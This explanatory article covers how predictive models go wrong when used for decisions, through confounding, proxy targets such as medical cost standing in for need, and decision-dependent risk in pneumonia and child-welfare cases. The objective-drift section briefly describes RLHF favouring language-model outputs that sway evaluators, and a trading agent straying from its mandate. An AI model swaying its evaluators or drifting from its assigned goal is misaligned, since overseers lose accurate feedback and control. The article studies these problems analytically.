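# When systems trained to predict are used to decide

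## What changes when a prediction is used to decide

A predictive model uses recorded facts about a case to estimate something unknown, such as the chance that a patient has sepsis, a borrower will default, or a defendant will miss a court date. People usually want the estimate to help them make a decision, such as whom to treat or whom to lend to. This practice is much older than computers. In 1693 the astronomer Edmund Halley turned records of births and deaths in the city of Breslau into a table of survival by age, and described how to use it to price life annuities. The machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) opens with Halley's table because the table forecasts deaths from past patterns, without any theory of why people die.

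Halley's case was easy because selling someone an annuity does not change how long they live. But a doctor who acts on a forecast that a patient will die hopes to prevent the death, which would make the forecast wrong. A model can predict very well and still lead to bad decisions when the action affects the outcome, or when the recorded outcome is a poor measure of what the decision maker cares about.

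### What training achieves

Most predictive models are built with supervised learning. A developer collects past cases, each with some features X (age, test results, payment history) and a recorded outcome Y, the prediction target. A loss function measures how bad a prediction is, given the actual Y. The developer looks for the prediction rule f with the lowest average loss on the past cases, hoping it will also have a low expected loss, E[loss(f(X), Y)], on new ones. Statisticians call this expected loss the rule's risk.

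The expectation assumes that old and new cases come from the same fixed joint distribution of X and Y. Carnegie Mellon University's lecture notes *Predictions and Decision Theory* (2022) explicitly assume, for now, that actions do not change this distribution, and leave decisions that do change it until later in the course.

The choice of loss settles what the model's output means. Take squared loss, (Y − c)², and consider all cases with the same features x. The expected loss of predicting the number c for them splits into two parts:

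E[(Y − c)² | X = x] = Var(Y | X = x) + (E[Y | X = x] − c)²

Changing c does not affect the variance. The other part is zero when c equals E[Y | X = x], the average outcome among cases with those features. So a model that minimises squared loss predicts the conditional mean, which is the probability of the event if Y is a yes-or-no event coded as 1 or 0. A model that minimises absolute loss predicts the median instead. For three patients with identical records who stayed in hospital for 2, 3 and 10 days, a prediction of 5 days minimises squared loss and a prediction of 3 days minimises absolute loss.

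Three common measures of predictive quality are accuracy, calibration and discrimination. Accuracy is the share of yes-or-no predictions that are correct. If 2 patients in 100 develop sepsis, a model that always predicts "no" is 98% accurate. Calibration is agreement between predicted and observed frequencies. Among patients with a predicted risk of 30%, about 30 in 100 should have the event. Discrimination is the ability to rank cases, usually measured by the AUC, the area under a curve that plots true positives against false positives at every threshold. An AUC of 0.80 means that a randomly chosen patient with the event has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it 80% of the time. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

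A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. *A clinician's guide for developing a prediction model* describes a model that gives a high-risk patient a 7% risk and a low-risk one 1%, when the observed rates are 70% and 10%. The model ranks the patients correctly, but a doctor who treats anyone above 20% would treat neither. The AUC also averages over thresholds that nobody would use. Hardt and Recht show two curves with the same AUC where, at a false positive rate of 10%, one has a true positive rate of 80% and the other only 50%.

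The Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system widely used in American hospitals, shows how much a model's reported performance can differ from its performance on the ward. Its reported AUC was above 0.80, but *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that an outside validation found it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while flagging too many without it. Some of this is ordinary predictive failure on new patients, which better training might fix, but harder problems arise even when the predictions are good.

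### From a forecast to an action

A policy is a rule that maps what the decision maker knows about a case to an action. The commonest kind is a threshold: treat if the predicted risk exceeds t. Choosing t takes something that no predictive model supplies, a utility, meaning a number for how good each result is. (Loss is utility with a minus sign.)

Suppose the loss from leaving an infection untreated is 9 units and the loss from giving a needless antibiotic is 1. For a patient with probability p of infection, withholding treatment has an expected loss of 9p and treating has an expected loss of 1 − p, so treatment is better whenever p is above 10%. If the loss from an untreated infection is actually 3 units, the right threshold is 25%, and a hospital using the 10% threshold will wrongly treat every patient between 10% and 25%, even if its probabilities are exact. *Between accurate prediction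 and poor decision making* (Bontempi, 2023) compares these two kinds of error in a two-action problem of this form. Errors in the assumed losses often did more damage than errors in the probabilities, and in some configurations they led to an expected loss three times higher than the best achievable. The exact multiple depends on the losses and error sizes that Bontempi chose, but in general, making an accurate prediction slightly more accurate is of little use if nobody knows the loss from a false alarm.

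*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) distinguishes clinical utility, which is whether a model leads to better decisions on average, from discrimination and calibration.

The costs in the antibiotic example also rest on an unstated assumption that the drug works. If nobody knows how well it works, the hospital needs a different kind of knowledge, which more data of the same kind may not provide.

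### Observing an action and taking it

The potential outcome Y(a) is what would happen in a case under action a. For a patient who might take a drug, Y(1) is the outcome with the drug and Y(0) is the outcome without it. Each patient has both potential outcomes, but only one is ever recorded, because the patient either took the drug or did not. The effect of the drug on that patient is Y(1) − Y(0), which nobody can observe directly.

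The notation do(a) marks an action that someone sets from outside. Hardt and Recht explain it by imagining the population as the output of a computer program. Conditioning on an action means running the program unchanged and keeping only the cases in which the action occurred. Intervening means overwriting the line that decides the action and running the program again. In their toy population, half the people exercise. Those who don't each have a one-in-three chance of being overweight and, independently, a one-in-three chance of heart disease. Those who do have neither. Among overweight people the rate of heart disease is 1/3, because none of them exercise. If an intervention makes everyone overweight without changing who exercises, the rate is 1/6, the same as in the original population.

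The same gap can reverse the apparent value of a treatment. Consider a hospital, with invented figures, whose doctors give a drug mostly to severe cases:

| Severity | Patients | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 500 | 10 of 100 (10%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |
| Severe | 500 | 160 of 400 (40%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |

Of the 500 patients who took the drug, 170 died, so P(death | drug) is 34%. Of the 500 who did not, 140 died, or 28%. The drug saves lives within each row, but these totals alone would suggest that it kills. To find P(death | do(drug)), we weight the death rate with the drug in each row by that row's share of all patients and add the results, which gives half of 10% plus half of 40%, or 25%. The same calculation without the drug gives 40%. Statisticians call this calculation the adjustment formula, and the difference between the observed and interventional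 figures confounding. The formula gives the right answer here only if severity is the one factor that affected both the doctors' decisions and survival. If doctors also relied on impressions they never wrote down, we could not tell from the records. Assigning the drug by coin toss would remove the problem, because nothing about the patient would then influence who gets it.

Better calibration does not solve this problem, as *2-Step Agent* (2026) shows with an example. The outcome is Y = X + N·A plus noise, where A is the dose (measured, say, from some standard dose, so that it can be negative) and N is the effect of each unit. The best forecast from X alone is X + 1 if past doses averaged +1 and N is +1, but also if past doses averaged −1 and N is −1. The same predictor can therefore be perfectly calibrated whether the treatment helps or harms. In the example, a decision maker with a false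 belief about past doses takes the forecast as evidence of harm, changes a correct decision to an incorrect one, and ends up worse off than without the model.

### Umbrellas and rain dances

Not every decision needs a causal study. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) illustrate this in *Prediction Policy Problems* with two toy decisions. A policymaker facing a drought is deciding whether to pay for a rain dance, and a commuter who has seen clouds is deciding whether to take an umbrella. The policymaker has to know whether rain dances cause rain, while the commuter only has to know how likely rain is.

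Let u(a, Y) be the payoff of action a when the outcome is Y. The effect on the payoff of a small change in the action is

du/da = ∂u/∂a + (∂u/∂Y) · (∂Y/∂a)

The term ∂u/∂a is the value of the action with the outcome held fixed. For an umbrella, that value depends on whether it rains, so evaluating it requires a forecast of Y. The remaining product is the value of changing the outcome multiplied by ∂Y/∂a, the causal effect of the action on the outcome. Umbrellas do not affect the weather, so ∂Y/∂a is zero and only the forecast matters. A rain dance has no direct benefit, so if we ignore the dancers' fee, ∂u/∂a is zero and only the causal effect matters.

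Prediction is enough for a decision when the action does not affect the predicted outcome and the decision maker knows the payoff of each action given that outcome. Past records can then be used to score any policy. Carrying an umbrella does not change whether it rains, for example, so it is easy to work out from weather records how each commuter would have fared with or without one. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, contrast this with a physician deciding whether to prescribe a drug. The records show each patient's outcome either with the drug or without it, but scoring a policy that would have treated some patients differently requires the outcome that was not recorded.

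It takes evidence to show that a real decision is like the umbrella case. Kleinberg and colleagues gave the example of hip and knee replacement. The operation is painful and recovery takes months, so it is futile for a patient who will soon die of something else. They predicted deaths from the insurance records of 98,090 older Americans who had the surgery in 2010. Overall, 4.2% died between one and twelve months after the operation, but among the tenth of patients with the highest predicted risk, 24% did. In a simulation, giving those patients' operations to eligible people at lower risk averted some 10,500 futile procedures a year. They excluded deaths in the first month because the surgery itself may have caused them, in which case the action would have affected the outcome. They also used signs such as visits for joint pain to check whether the riskiest patients might have had the most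 to gain, and found no such pattern, which is decent though indirect evidence for the payoff condition.

Bail fits less well. The same paper lists it as a prediction problem because a judge's decision depends on the chance that the defendant will commit a crime. But detention affects that chance. Analysts handle this by predicting only the outcome under release and assuming that they know the outcome under detention. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020) makes this assumption explicit. It adds that a judge may care about things the prediction target omits, such as the defendant's own well-being or whether someone depends on the defendant for care. A high AUC is no evidence that a problem is umbrella-like, because that is a claim about the world and not about predictive accuracy.

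### Objective drift

When those conditions fail, a system can undergo objective drift, which is a growing difference between the goal people built it to serve and what its use actually promotes, even if its training loss has not changed. The similar term "goal drift" is narrower. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) uses it for an autonomous agent that gradually strays from its assigned objective, such as a trading agent that buys shares in breach of a "green" mandate. Objective drift can also affect a system that is not an agent, such as a risk score in a spreadsheet. It can happen in three ways.

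When a prediction is used to decide, the predicted quantity can replace the goal. A health system that wants to find the sickest patients may predict their medical costs, because it has cost records, and then allocate care by predicted cost. *When Optimization Meets Human Intent* (2026) makes the same point about reward models, which predict human judgements of an AI system's output. Accurate predictions can still leave users dissatisfied if the predicted quantity omits part of what they need.

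Acting on a model's predictions can change the conditions the model was fitted to. In the hospital above, 90 of the 500 mild cases died, so a well-calibrated model would give a mild case a risk of 18%. That figure reflects the drug's benefit to the 100 who received it. If the hospital decides that 18% is low enough to stop giving mild cases the drug, their risk rises to 20%, so relying on the forecast makes it wrong. Repeated retraining on new records may or may not produce a model that further retraining would leave unchanged, a property called performative stability.

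The target can be substituted, or the world can change, without any change to the model. Its parameters can stay fixed after deployment, and its loss on the original test data will then be exactly the same, so an engineer who inspects only the model will find nothing wrong.

The remaining route does alter the model, because training can start to select models for their effects. In ordinary supervised learning, the outcomes are recorded before the model predicts them, so a model can lower its loss only by matching them more closely. But if developers keep whichever version of a model gets more clicks or better ratings once people have seen its outputs, a version whose outputs sway people has an advantage over one whose outputs are merely true. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback,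 which trains language models on people's ratings, selects models in this way because it rewards outputs for their effects on the evaluators. They propose consequence-invariant training instead, in which the real-world effects of a model's outputs never influence which model the training process selects. Their argument holds even if the model intends nothing, since selection alone can favor outputs that sway evaluators. The strength of this pressure must depend on how easily the evaluators can be swayed, and someone checking a sum is harder to sway than someone judging advice.

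## Choosing what to predict in place of the real goal

A measurable quantity usually replaces the real goal before anyone trains a model. An employer wants good staff and a hospital wants healthy patients, but a developer can only train a model to predict what a database records. Problem formulation means turning a practical aim into a population, a prediction target and a loss function. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) gives the example of a lender who wants to know whether an applicant is creditworthy and settles for predicting the probability of a missed payment.

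The choice of target can change who benefits from a policy. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes how American colleges use predictions to hand out financial aid. A college with $20,000 to give can offer it all to one needy student, or offer $5,000 each to four wealthier students who would otherwise go elsewhere. The four pay the rest of their tuition, which brings in an extra $240,000 over four years. A model that predicts how applicants respond to price will help the college find those four. A college that wanted the most diverse class likely to graduate would need a model that predicts something else.

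The population and the list of possible actions are choices too, as Mitchell and colleagues point out. A pretrial risk model covers people the police have arrested, so a fairness check on that population will miss any unfairness in the arrests. And if a court considers only release, bail and detention, even a perfect forecast of missed court dates will not lead it to text defendants a reminder.

### How a car-finance company defined a good lead

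Passi and Barocas studied how companies make these choices. One of them worked for six months in 2017 as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce firm. One of the firm's subsidiaries, which they call CarCorp, sold car dealers "leads", the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan. CarCorp wanted better leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

Staff disagreed about what made a lead good. Some looked at salary, others at whether the dealer stocked the car the person wanted. They eventually agreed that a good lead was one the dealer could finance, so the task became matching each person to the dealer most likely to approve them. But dealers had little reason to tell CarCorp whom they had approved, and few did, so the data scientists decided that matching was impossible.

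CarCorp had credit scores for about a tenth of its leads, but only as ranges. Market research suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances, so the team redefined a good lead as a person with a score above 500. This also spared a data scientist most of the work of reconciling the different ranges that suppliers used. The approach still failed because many people fell in the range 476–525, which straddles the cutoff, and the best models there did slightly better than a coin flip. The team considered buying more data but could not tell whether it would help without paying for it first. The company halted the project two months later.

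The two versions of the task would have treated borrowers differently. Matching would have given almost everyone some chance of reaching a dealer, but it would have copied any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions. The cutoff would have excluded everyone below 500, including people like those dealers had financed before, though it might also have sent dealers customers they usually overlooked. The project team never explicitly debated this difference and chose based on the available data and the cost of getting more. Afterwards, a business analyst blamed the failure on the difficulty of telling one low credit score from another, which suggests that the team was treating the proxy as the goal before it had a working model.

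This is one project at one firm, although Passi and Barocas saw similar patterns in other projects there. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025) reports interviews with fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare, who also built their targets by making do with the data they already had. Interviews and fieldwork can show that this practice exists, but not how much harm it does.

### Construct validity

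Social scientists have long had to measure things they cannot observe, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies their methods to predictive systems. A construct is an unobservable quantity, such as teacher effectiveness or need for medical care. An operationalization is a way of measuring the construct from things people can observe. Construct validity is how well that measurement captures the construct.

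A measure should also be reliable, giving similar results when what it measures has not changed. A model that rated teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores gave a New York teacher with 26 years' experience 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though teaching rarely improves that fast.

Ordinary accuracy tests cannot establish construct validity, because the test data contain the same target as the training data. The evidence has to come from elsewhere. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects:

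| Aspect | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the numbers look plausible? | A jump from 6 to 96 in a year does not |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Arrest records omit many crimes and include false arrests |
| Convergent | Does it agree with sound measures of the same thing? | A teacher with excellent reviews got a low score |
| Discriminant | Does it track something it should not? | A measure of social status that matched gender perfectly would be suspect |
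| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that are not part of the measure? | Height should partly predict weight |
| Hypothesis | Does it bear out what researchers know about the construct? | Low income goes with poor health, as low status should, but wealthy students are an exception |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Schools that live by test scores teach to the test |

Jacobs and Wallach insist that validity is a matter of degree, so none of these is a pass-or-fail test. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) extends the idea to evaluations of AI agents, in which errors can compound across successive automated stages.

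A target can go wrong in three ways, and each needs a different fix. The first is that it can measure the wrong thing. For example, a hospital's billing records can be accurate but still be a poor measure of illness. The fix is to find or create a better target.

A proxy may measure the right thing, but with an error that differs between groups. Suppose that 20% of people in each of two neighborhoods commit an offense, and that the police catch half the offenders in the first neighborhood and a quarter in the second. The arrest rates are 10% and 5%, so a model that is perfectly calibrated on arrests will rate people in the first neighborhood as twice as risky. The test data contain the same error, so it won't lower the model's measured accuracy. Correcting the error requires independent evidence of how many offenses go unrecorded in each neighborhood.

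Finally, a target may leave out goals that nobody recorded, a problem economists call omitted payoff bias. A firm that hires the applicants with the highest predicted sales may end up with people who close deals but are rude to customers. This can happen even when the sales figures are accurate and worth caring about. The firm has to start recording how employees treat customers or let someone consider it when hiring.

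The accuracy of data depends on what they are supposed to measure. Medical bills measure spending accurately, but as a measure of need they have an error that differs by race.

### Medical cost as a stand-in for medical need

American health systems run "high-risk care management" programs, which give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. Commercial algorithms help choose the patients, and by industry estimates they score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the program and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

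The hospital wanted to enroll the patients who would benefit most. It assumed these were the patients with the greatest needs, and the developer used future cost to represent need. The model used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict total medical spending the following year.

The scores predicted cost well for both Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who checked only whether the scores were calibrated on cost would have found little racial bias.

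But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Counts of diagnoses depend partly on who gets to see a doctor, but laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia, and higher cholesterol. The researchers then simulated an algorithm without this gap by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients on either side of the threshold were equally ill. The Black share of patients above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

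The gap arose because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of coverage probably doesn't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest poverty, which makes it harder to reach a doctor or take time off work, as well as distrust of the health system and discrimination within it.

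A better fit to cost could not have closed the gap. A model that minimises squared loss predicts E[C | X], the average cost C of patients with features X. The number of illnesses, H, does not appear in the loss at all. Take the extreme case of a model that predicts every patient's bill to the dollar, and suppose for simplicity that each chronic condition adds $2,000 a year, while Black patients cost $1,800 less than equally ill white patients:

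C = 2,000 · H for white patients

C = 2,000 · H − 1,800 for Black patients

A white patient with 4 conditions has a predicted cost of $8,000, and Black patients with the same score have an average of 4.9 conditions. Care for Black patients costs $1,800 less than care for white patients with the same number of conditions, and an accurate model has to reproduce that difference. The gap in health is therefore 0.9 conditions even though the prediction error is zero.

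Changing the target did make a difference. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models in the same way on the same hospital's data, each with a different target, and compared the patients at or above the 97th percentile:

| Prediction target | Black patients in this group | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
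| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Each of these targets is a defensible sign of who needs help, and each model predicted the other models' targets reasonably well. Yet the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group was nearly twice as large under the last model as under the first.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers then kept the inputs and the training process but replaced cost as the target with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Some of that drop follows from the choice of target, since the new target included health and the measure of bias counted illnesses. It is also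 unknown whether the program helps the sickest patients most.

### The case against predictive optimization

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, argue that failures of this kind are typical of a whole class of systems. By predictive optimization they mean using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then making a decision about that person on the basis of the prediction. A welfare office that automates its written eligibility rules is not doing this, and neither is a school that trains a model to copy its essay graders. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

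1. Developers promote these systems as accurate, fair and efficient. A system that does not keep those promises is not legitimate.
2. Seven shortcomings undermine the promises.
3. The shortcomings arise from steps that all such systems share, such as choosing a target and collecting past data, so new systems will probably have them too.
4. Technical fixes cannot remove them without giving up what makes the approach attractive.
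5. Anyone who exercises power over others owes them a justification.

At present, critics have to show that each system is harmful. Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should instead have to justify each one before using it. Their project website calls any application illegitimate by default unless its developer explains how it avoids the flaws they identify.

They read 387 news articles, papers, reports and descriptions of modeling contests, found 47 applications, and picked eight for their importance and reach. These include COMPAS, which American courts use to assess defendants; a tool in Allegheny County that flags families for child maltreatment investigations; and ImpactPro, which they identify as the health-cost algorithm. They then looked for evidence of each of the seven criticisms in each of the eight applications. Their blog post *AI cannot predict the future. But companies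 keep trying (and failing)* says they drew the criticisms from more than 100 papers.

The criticisms are:

- Good predictions may not lead to good decisions. A student may be likely to drop out because of a move to another city, in which case extra tutoring is no use.
- The target may not match the goal, as with cost and need.
- The training data may not match the place of use. One pretrial tool drew on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions, but in some places that adopted it violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common, and the tool's thresholds led to too many detentions.
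- Social outcomes are hard to predict. A simple model with two inputs did nearly as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137.
- Some differences between groups have no technical fix. If two groups reoffend at different rates, a calibrated score cannot in general also give them equal false positive rates.
- People need a way to contest mistakes, and providing one eats into the savings. A Dutch system wrongly accused some 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, often because of incorrect data, and they had no recourse.
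- People change their behavior to suit the measure, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Under a proposal to give kidneys to the patients who would gain the most years of life, patients would have had less reason to look after their kidneys, because early failure would improve their chances of a transplant.

Wang and colleagues found some evidence for every criticism in every application, 56 combinations in all. The evidence is partial or circumstantial in more than half of these, including all seven for Velogica, a life insurance tool. They attribute this to companies' secrecy and a lack of research. But they drew their criticisms from past controversies, some about the same systems, so the fit is unsurprising. Premise 3 therefore depends mostly on the argument about shared steps.

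### How well the argument survives

People who make decisions without a model also rely on proxies. In the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors helped decide who joined the program, and 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and selecting those with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have given 26.9%. So the doctors corrected only a small part of the algorithm's bias.

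There is also a general argument for statistical rules, which goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) sets it out. Suppose that n people share the same recorded features, and that a fraction q of them turn out to have the outcome. If S(p, y) is the score for predicting p when the outcome is y, then giving all of them the prediction p earns a total of

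n · [q · S(p, 1) + (1 − q) · S(p, 0)]

The best p depends only on q, and we can learn q from past records if the future resembles the past. An expert with only the same recorded facts cannot do better on average than a rule that uses the right q.

Comparisons in which a statistical rule predicts better than experts are a good reply to anyone who thinks that experts predict better from the same records. They do not help with choosing what to predict, because they test predictions against the recorded outcome. If a court cares about crime but the recorded outcome is arrest, they show only that the rule is better at predicting arrests.

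Wang and colleagues accept that human judgment is noisy, costly and biased. They suggest alternatives to it, including lotteries among qualified applicants and simple public categories. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, American authorities used categories such as age and occupation to decide who got them first. Health workers were given priority partly in recognition of the risks they had taken, and the public could understand the order and argue about it. Wang and colleagues admit that well-organized groups may win favorable categories for themselves, and that a flawed predictive system may be legitimate if every alternative does serious harm. Developers therefore have to justify a system by comparing it with the alternatives. They could do this by showing that it serves the real goal better than current practice does, but showing only that it predicts the target better would not be enough.

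Another reply is that some targets are close to the goal. A life insurer, for example, wants to know when its customers will die, and deaths are well recorded. Wang and colleagues say that some mismatch will always remain, but the same is true of nearly all measurement, so the existence of a mismatch cannot be enough to condemn a system. The size of the mismatch matters, and so does whether it affects one group more than others.

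Wang and colleagues have a stronger objection to a case that looks easy, the hip and knee replacements that Kleinberg and colleagues analyzed. Withholding surgery from the riskiest tenth of patients would each year postpone it for 38,533 people who would have lived, or nearly four for each futile operation averted. Other patients would get those operations, so the benefit would not all be lost. Wang and colleagues also grant that their objection is weaker if the model selects only the riskiest 1%. Still, some patients would accept a high risk of dying soon for a chance of less pain, and death records don't include that preference.

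Premise 4 is the weakest. Changing the health algorithm's target removed most of its measured bias, and the repaired algorithm still used machine learning to predict individuals' futures. Wang and colleagues argue, fairly, that better causal methods need extra assumptions or local data, so a developer can no longer sell a cheap product that works anywhere. But they also say that repairs such as causal evaluation and simpler models move a system slightly away from their definition of predictive optimization. If every successful repair counts as leaving that category, the premise becomes true by definition. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they no longer call predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate" but say that it fails on its own terms.

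Their conclusion about the burden of justification can hold without premise 4. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the fault because they had the algorithm's inputs, target and scores, as well as patients' health records. Outsiders rarely get all of these. Once told of the fault, the manufacturer confirmed it in its own data on millions of patients. Developers are usually in the best position to compare a target with independent evidence about the goal, so it is reasonable to require this comparison before anyone uses the system, even if many systems would pass.

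## Risk, benefit and the effect of a decision

Even a well-chosen prediction target can mislead a decision maker. A hospital that wants to prevent deaths can record every death accurately, but whether a patient died depended partly on what the doctors did. A model trained on those records learns to predict outcomes that past decisions partly produced, which researchers call decision dependency.

Let T be 1 for people who received some form of help and 0 for everyone else, and let Y be 1 if something bad happened. Someone deciding whom to help could then ask for any of these quantities:

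- Recorded risk, E[Y | X], is the average outcome for people with features X under whatever mix of decisions people made in the past.
- Baseline risk, E[Y(0) | X], is the average outcome if none of them received help.
- The effect of helping is E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X]. Since Y is a bad outcome, help that works makes this number negative, and the size of the drop is the benefit.

A manager planning next year's beds, who expects doctors to keep working as they do now, needs recorded risk. A doctor wondering whether a patient would be safe without treatment needs baseline risk. A clinic with 10 places for 100 patients may care most about benefit.

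A person's recorded outcome is Y = Y(0) + T · (Y(1) − Y(0)). Averaging over people with the same features gives

E[Y | X] = E[Y(0) | X] + P(T = 1 | X) · E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X, T = 1]

Recorded risk therefore differs from baseline risk by the share of people who got help times the average effect on them. In the invented hospital from the first section, the gap for mild cases is 2 points (18% instead of 20%). Among severe cases, four fifths got the drug and it cut their risk by 20 points, so the gap is 16 points. A model of recorded risk is furthest from baseline risk for the patients whom doctors treated most often and most successfully.

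### Pneumonia and asthma

In the 1990s, Cooper and colleagues tested whether a model could help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to treat in hospital and which at home. They trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 cases to predict deaths among hospital patients and tested them on another 4,352, according to the 1997 abstract reproduced in seminar slides from Brunel University (2018). Neural networks were the most accurate, but the researchers judged them unsafe to use on patients and chose logistic regression, a simpler method whose workings people can inspect.

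They were worried by a rule from another of the models, which produced rules that people could read. The rule was that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017) explains that the pattern was true because doctors considered these patients to be at very high risk, treated them aggressively and often sent them to intensive care. People with asthma also tended to seek care sooner. If a hospital had used the model to send low-risk patients home, it would have sent home people with asthma without the treatment that had kept such patients alive. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because those patients had received the same kind of care.

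Years later, researchers fitted a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input so that people can examine each curve on its own. Chest pain and heart disease had the same apparent protective effect as asthma. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk abstract from the AAAS, an American scientific society, suggests that the old neural network had probably learned these patterns too. Nobody had noticed because the rule-based model happened not to produce rules about them.

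An expert who spots such a curve can edit it, but has to know what to replace it with. Some of the apparent protection may be real even for patients treated at home, since someone who sees a doctor early probably has a better chance, so deleting the asthma effect may not give the right baseline risk.

### Estimating risk under one action

Call workers at American child-welfare hotlines face a similar decision. They receive over 4.1 million calls a year about abuse and neglect, and for each one they either open an investigation ("screen in") or do not ("screen out"). To decide, they want to know how much danger the child would be in if they screened the call out. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) shows how to estimate this from past calls. Here T = 1 means a worker screened the call in, and Y = 1 means someone called the hotline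 about the child again within six months.

One method is outcome regression, which uses only the calls that workers screened out:

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y(0) | X, T = 0] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

The first equality assumes ignorability, which means that among calls with the same recorded features, the worker's decision was unrelated to what would have happened without an investigation. The second assumes consistency, which means that the recorded outcome of a screened-out call is its outcome without an investigation. Consistency also requires that investigating one family does not affect another's outcome. If both assumptions hold, a developer can train an ordinary model on the screened-out calls.

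The other method, inverse weighting, makes the screened-out calls stand in for all calls. Each gets a weight w = 1 / P(T = 0 | X), and the screened-in calls get a weight of zero. Then

E[wY | X] = P(T = 0 | X) · E[Y | X, T = 0] / P(T = 0 | X) = E[Y | X, T = 0] = E[Y(0) | X]

In the invented hospital, doctors left 400 of the 500 mild cases untreated, so each of those counts as 1.25 patients. They left only 100 of the 500 severe cases untreated, so each of those counts as 5. The 80 deaths among untreated mild cases then count as 100, and the 60 among untreated severe cases count as 300. The total is 400 deaths per 1,000 patients, the same 40% that the adjustment formula gave.

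Ignorability fails when decision makers use information that is not in the data. Suppose 100 calls have identical records, but in half of them the caller sounds terrified, which nobody writes down. Without an investigation, the risk is 60% for the children in those calls and 20% for the others, so the average is 40%. A sensible worker screens in 40 of the 50 alarming calls and 10 of the rest. Only 10 of the 50 calls screened out are alarming, so their average risk is 28%. Both methods would give 28% instead of 40%, and more data of the same kind would only make the wrong answer more precise. No test on the records can rule out this error. Coston and colleagues think the assumption may be reasonable for their data, which contain most of what call workers see, including the workers' own ratings of risk and danger.

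Overlap is the assumption that every kind of case had some chance of getting the action in question. If workers always investigated when a child had previously been removed from home, there are no screened-out cases of that kind to learn from, and any estimate for them is a guess based on other children. Estimates are also unreliable when the action was possible but very rare. If workers screened out 1 in 100 such calls, each of those calls would get a weight of 100, and a few families could determine the result. Coston and colleagues suggest leaving out cases where the decision was nearly certain, on the grounds that workers already know what to do with them. That is sensible if the old practice was right, but it doesn't help anyone check whether it was. All the patients in the pneumonia study were in hospital, so neither formula could have used their records to find the risk of treating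 someone at home.

### Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County

Coston and colleagues tried this on more than 30,000 calls from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, each with over 1,000 features. They trained one model of recorded risk on all the calls and one model of baseline risk on the screened-out calls. Earlier work had predicted whether the authorities would place a child outside the home. Placement happens only after an investigation, so it cannot measure the risk of not investigating.

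The better model depended on how they did the test. Judged against the recorded outcomes of all calls, the recorded-risk model won. The two did about equally well on the screened-out calls alone. Coston and colleagues then used a doubly robust estimate, which combines both formulas. If s(X) is the predicted baseline risk, it averages

s(X) + w · (Y − s(X))

over all calls. If s is right, the errors Y − s(X) average out to zero. If the weights are right, the second term corrects the mistakes in s. The estimate therefore needs only one of the two to be right, although it still depends on ignorability and overlap. By this test the baseline-risk model was better, and the recorded-risk model underestimated the danger to children whose calls workers had screened in.

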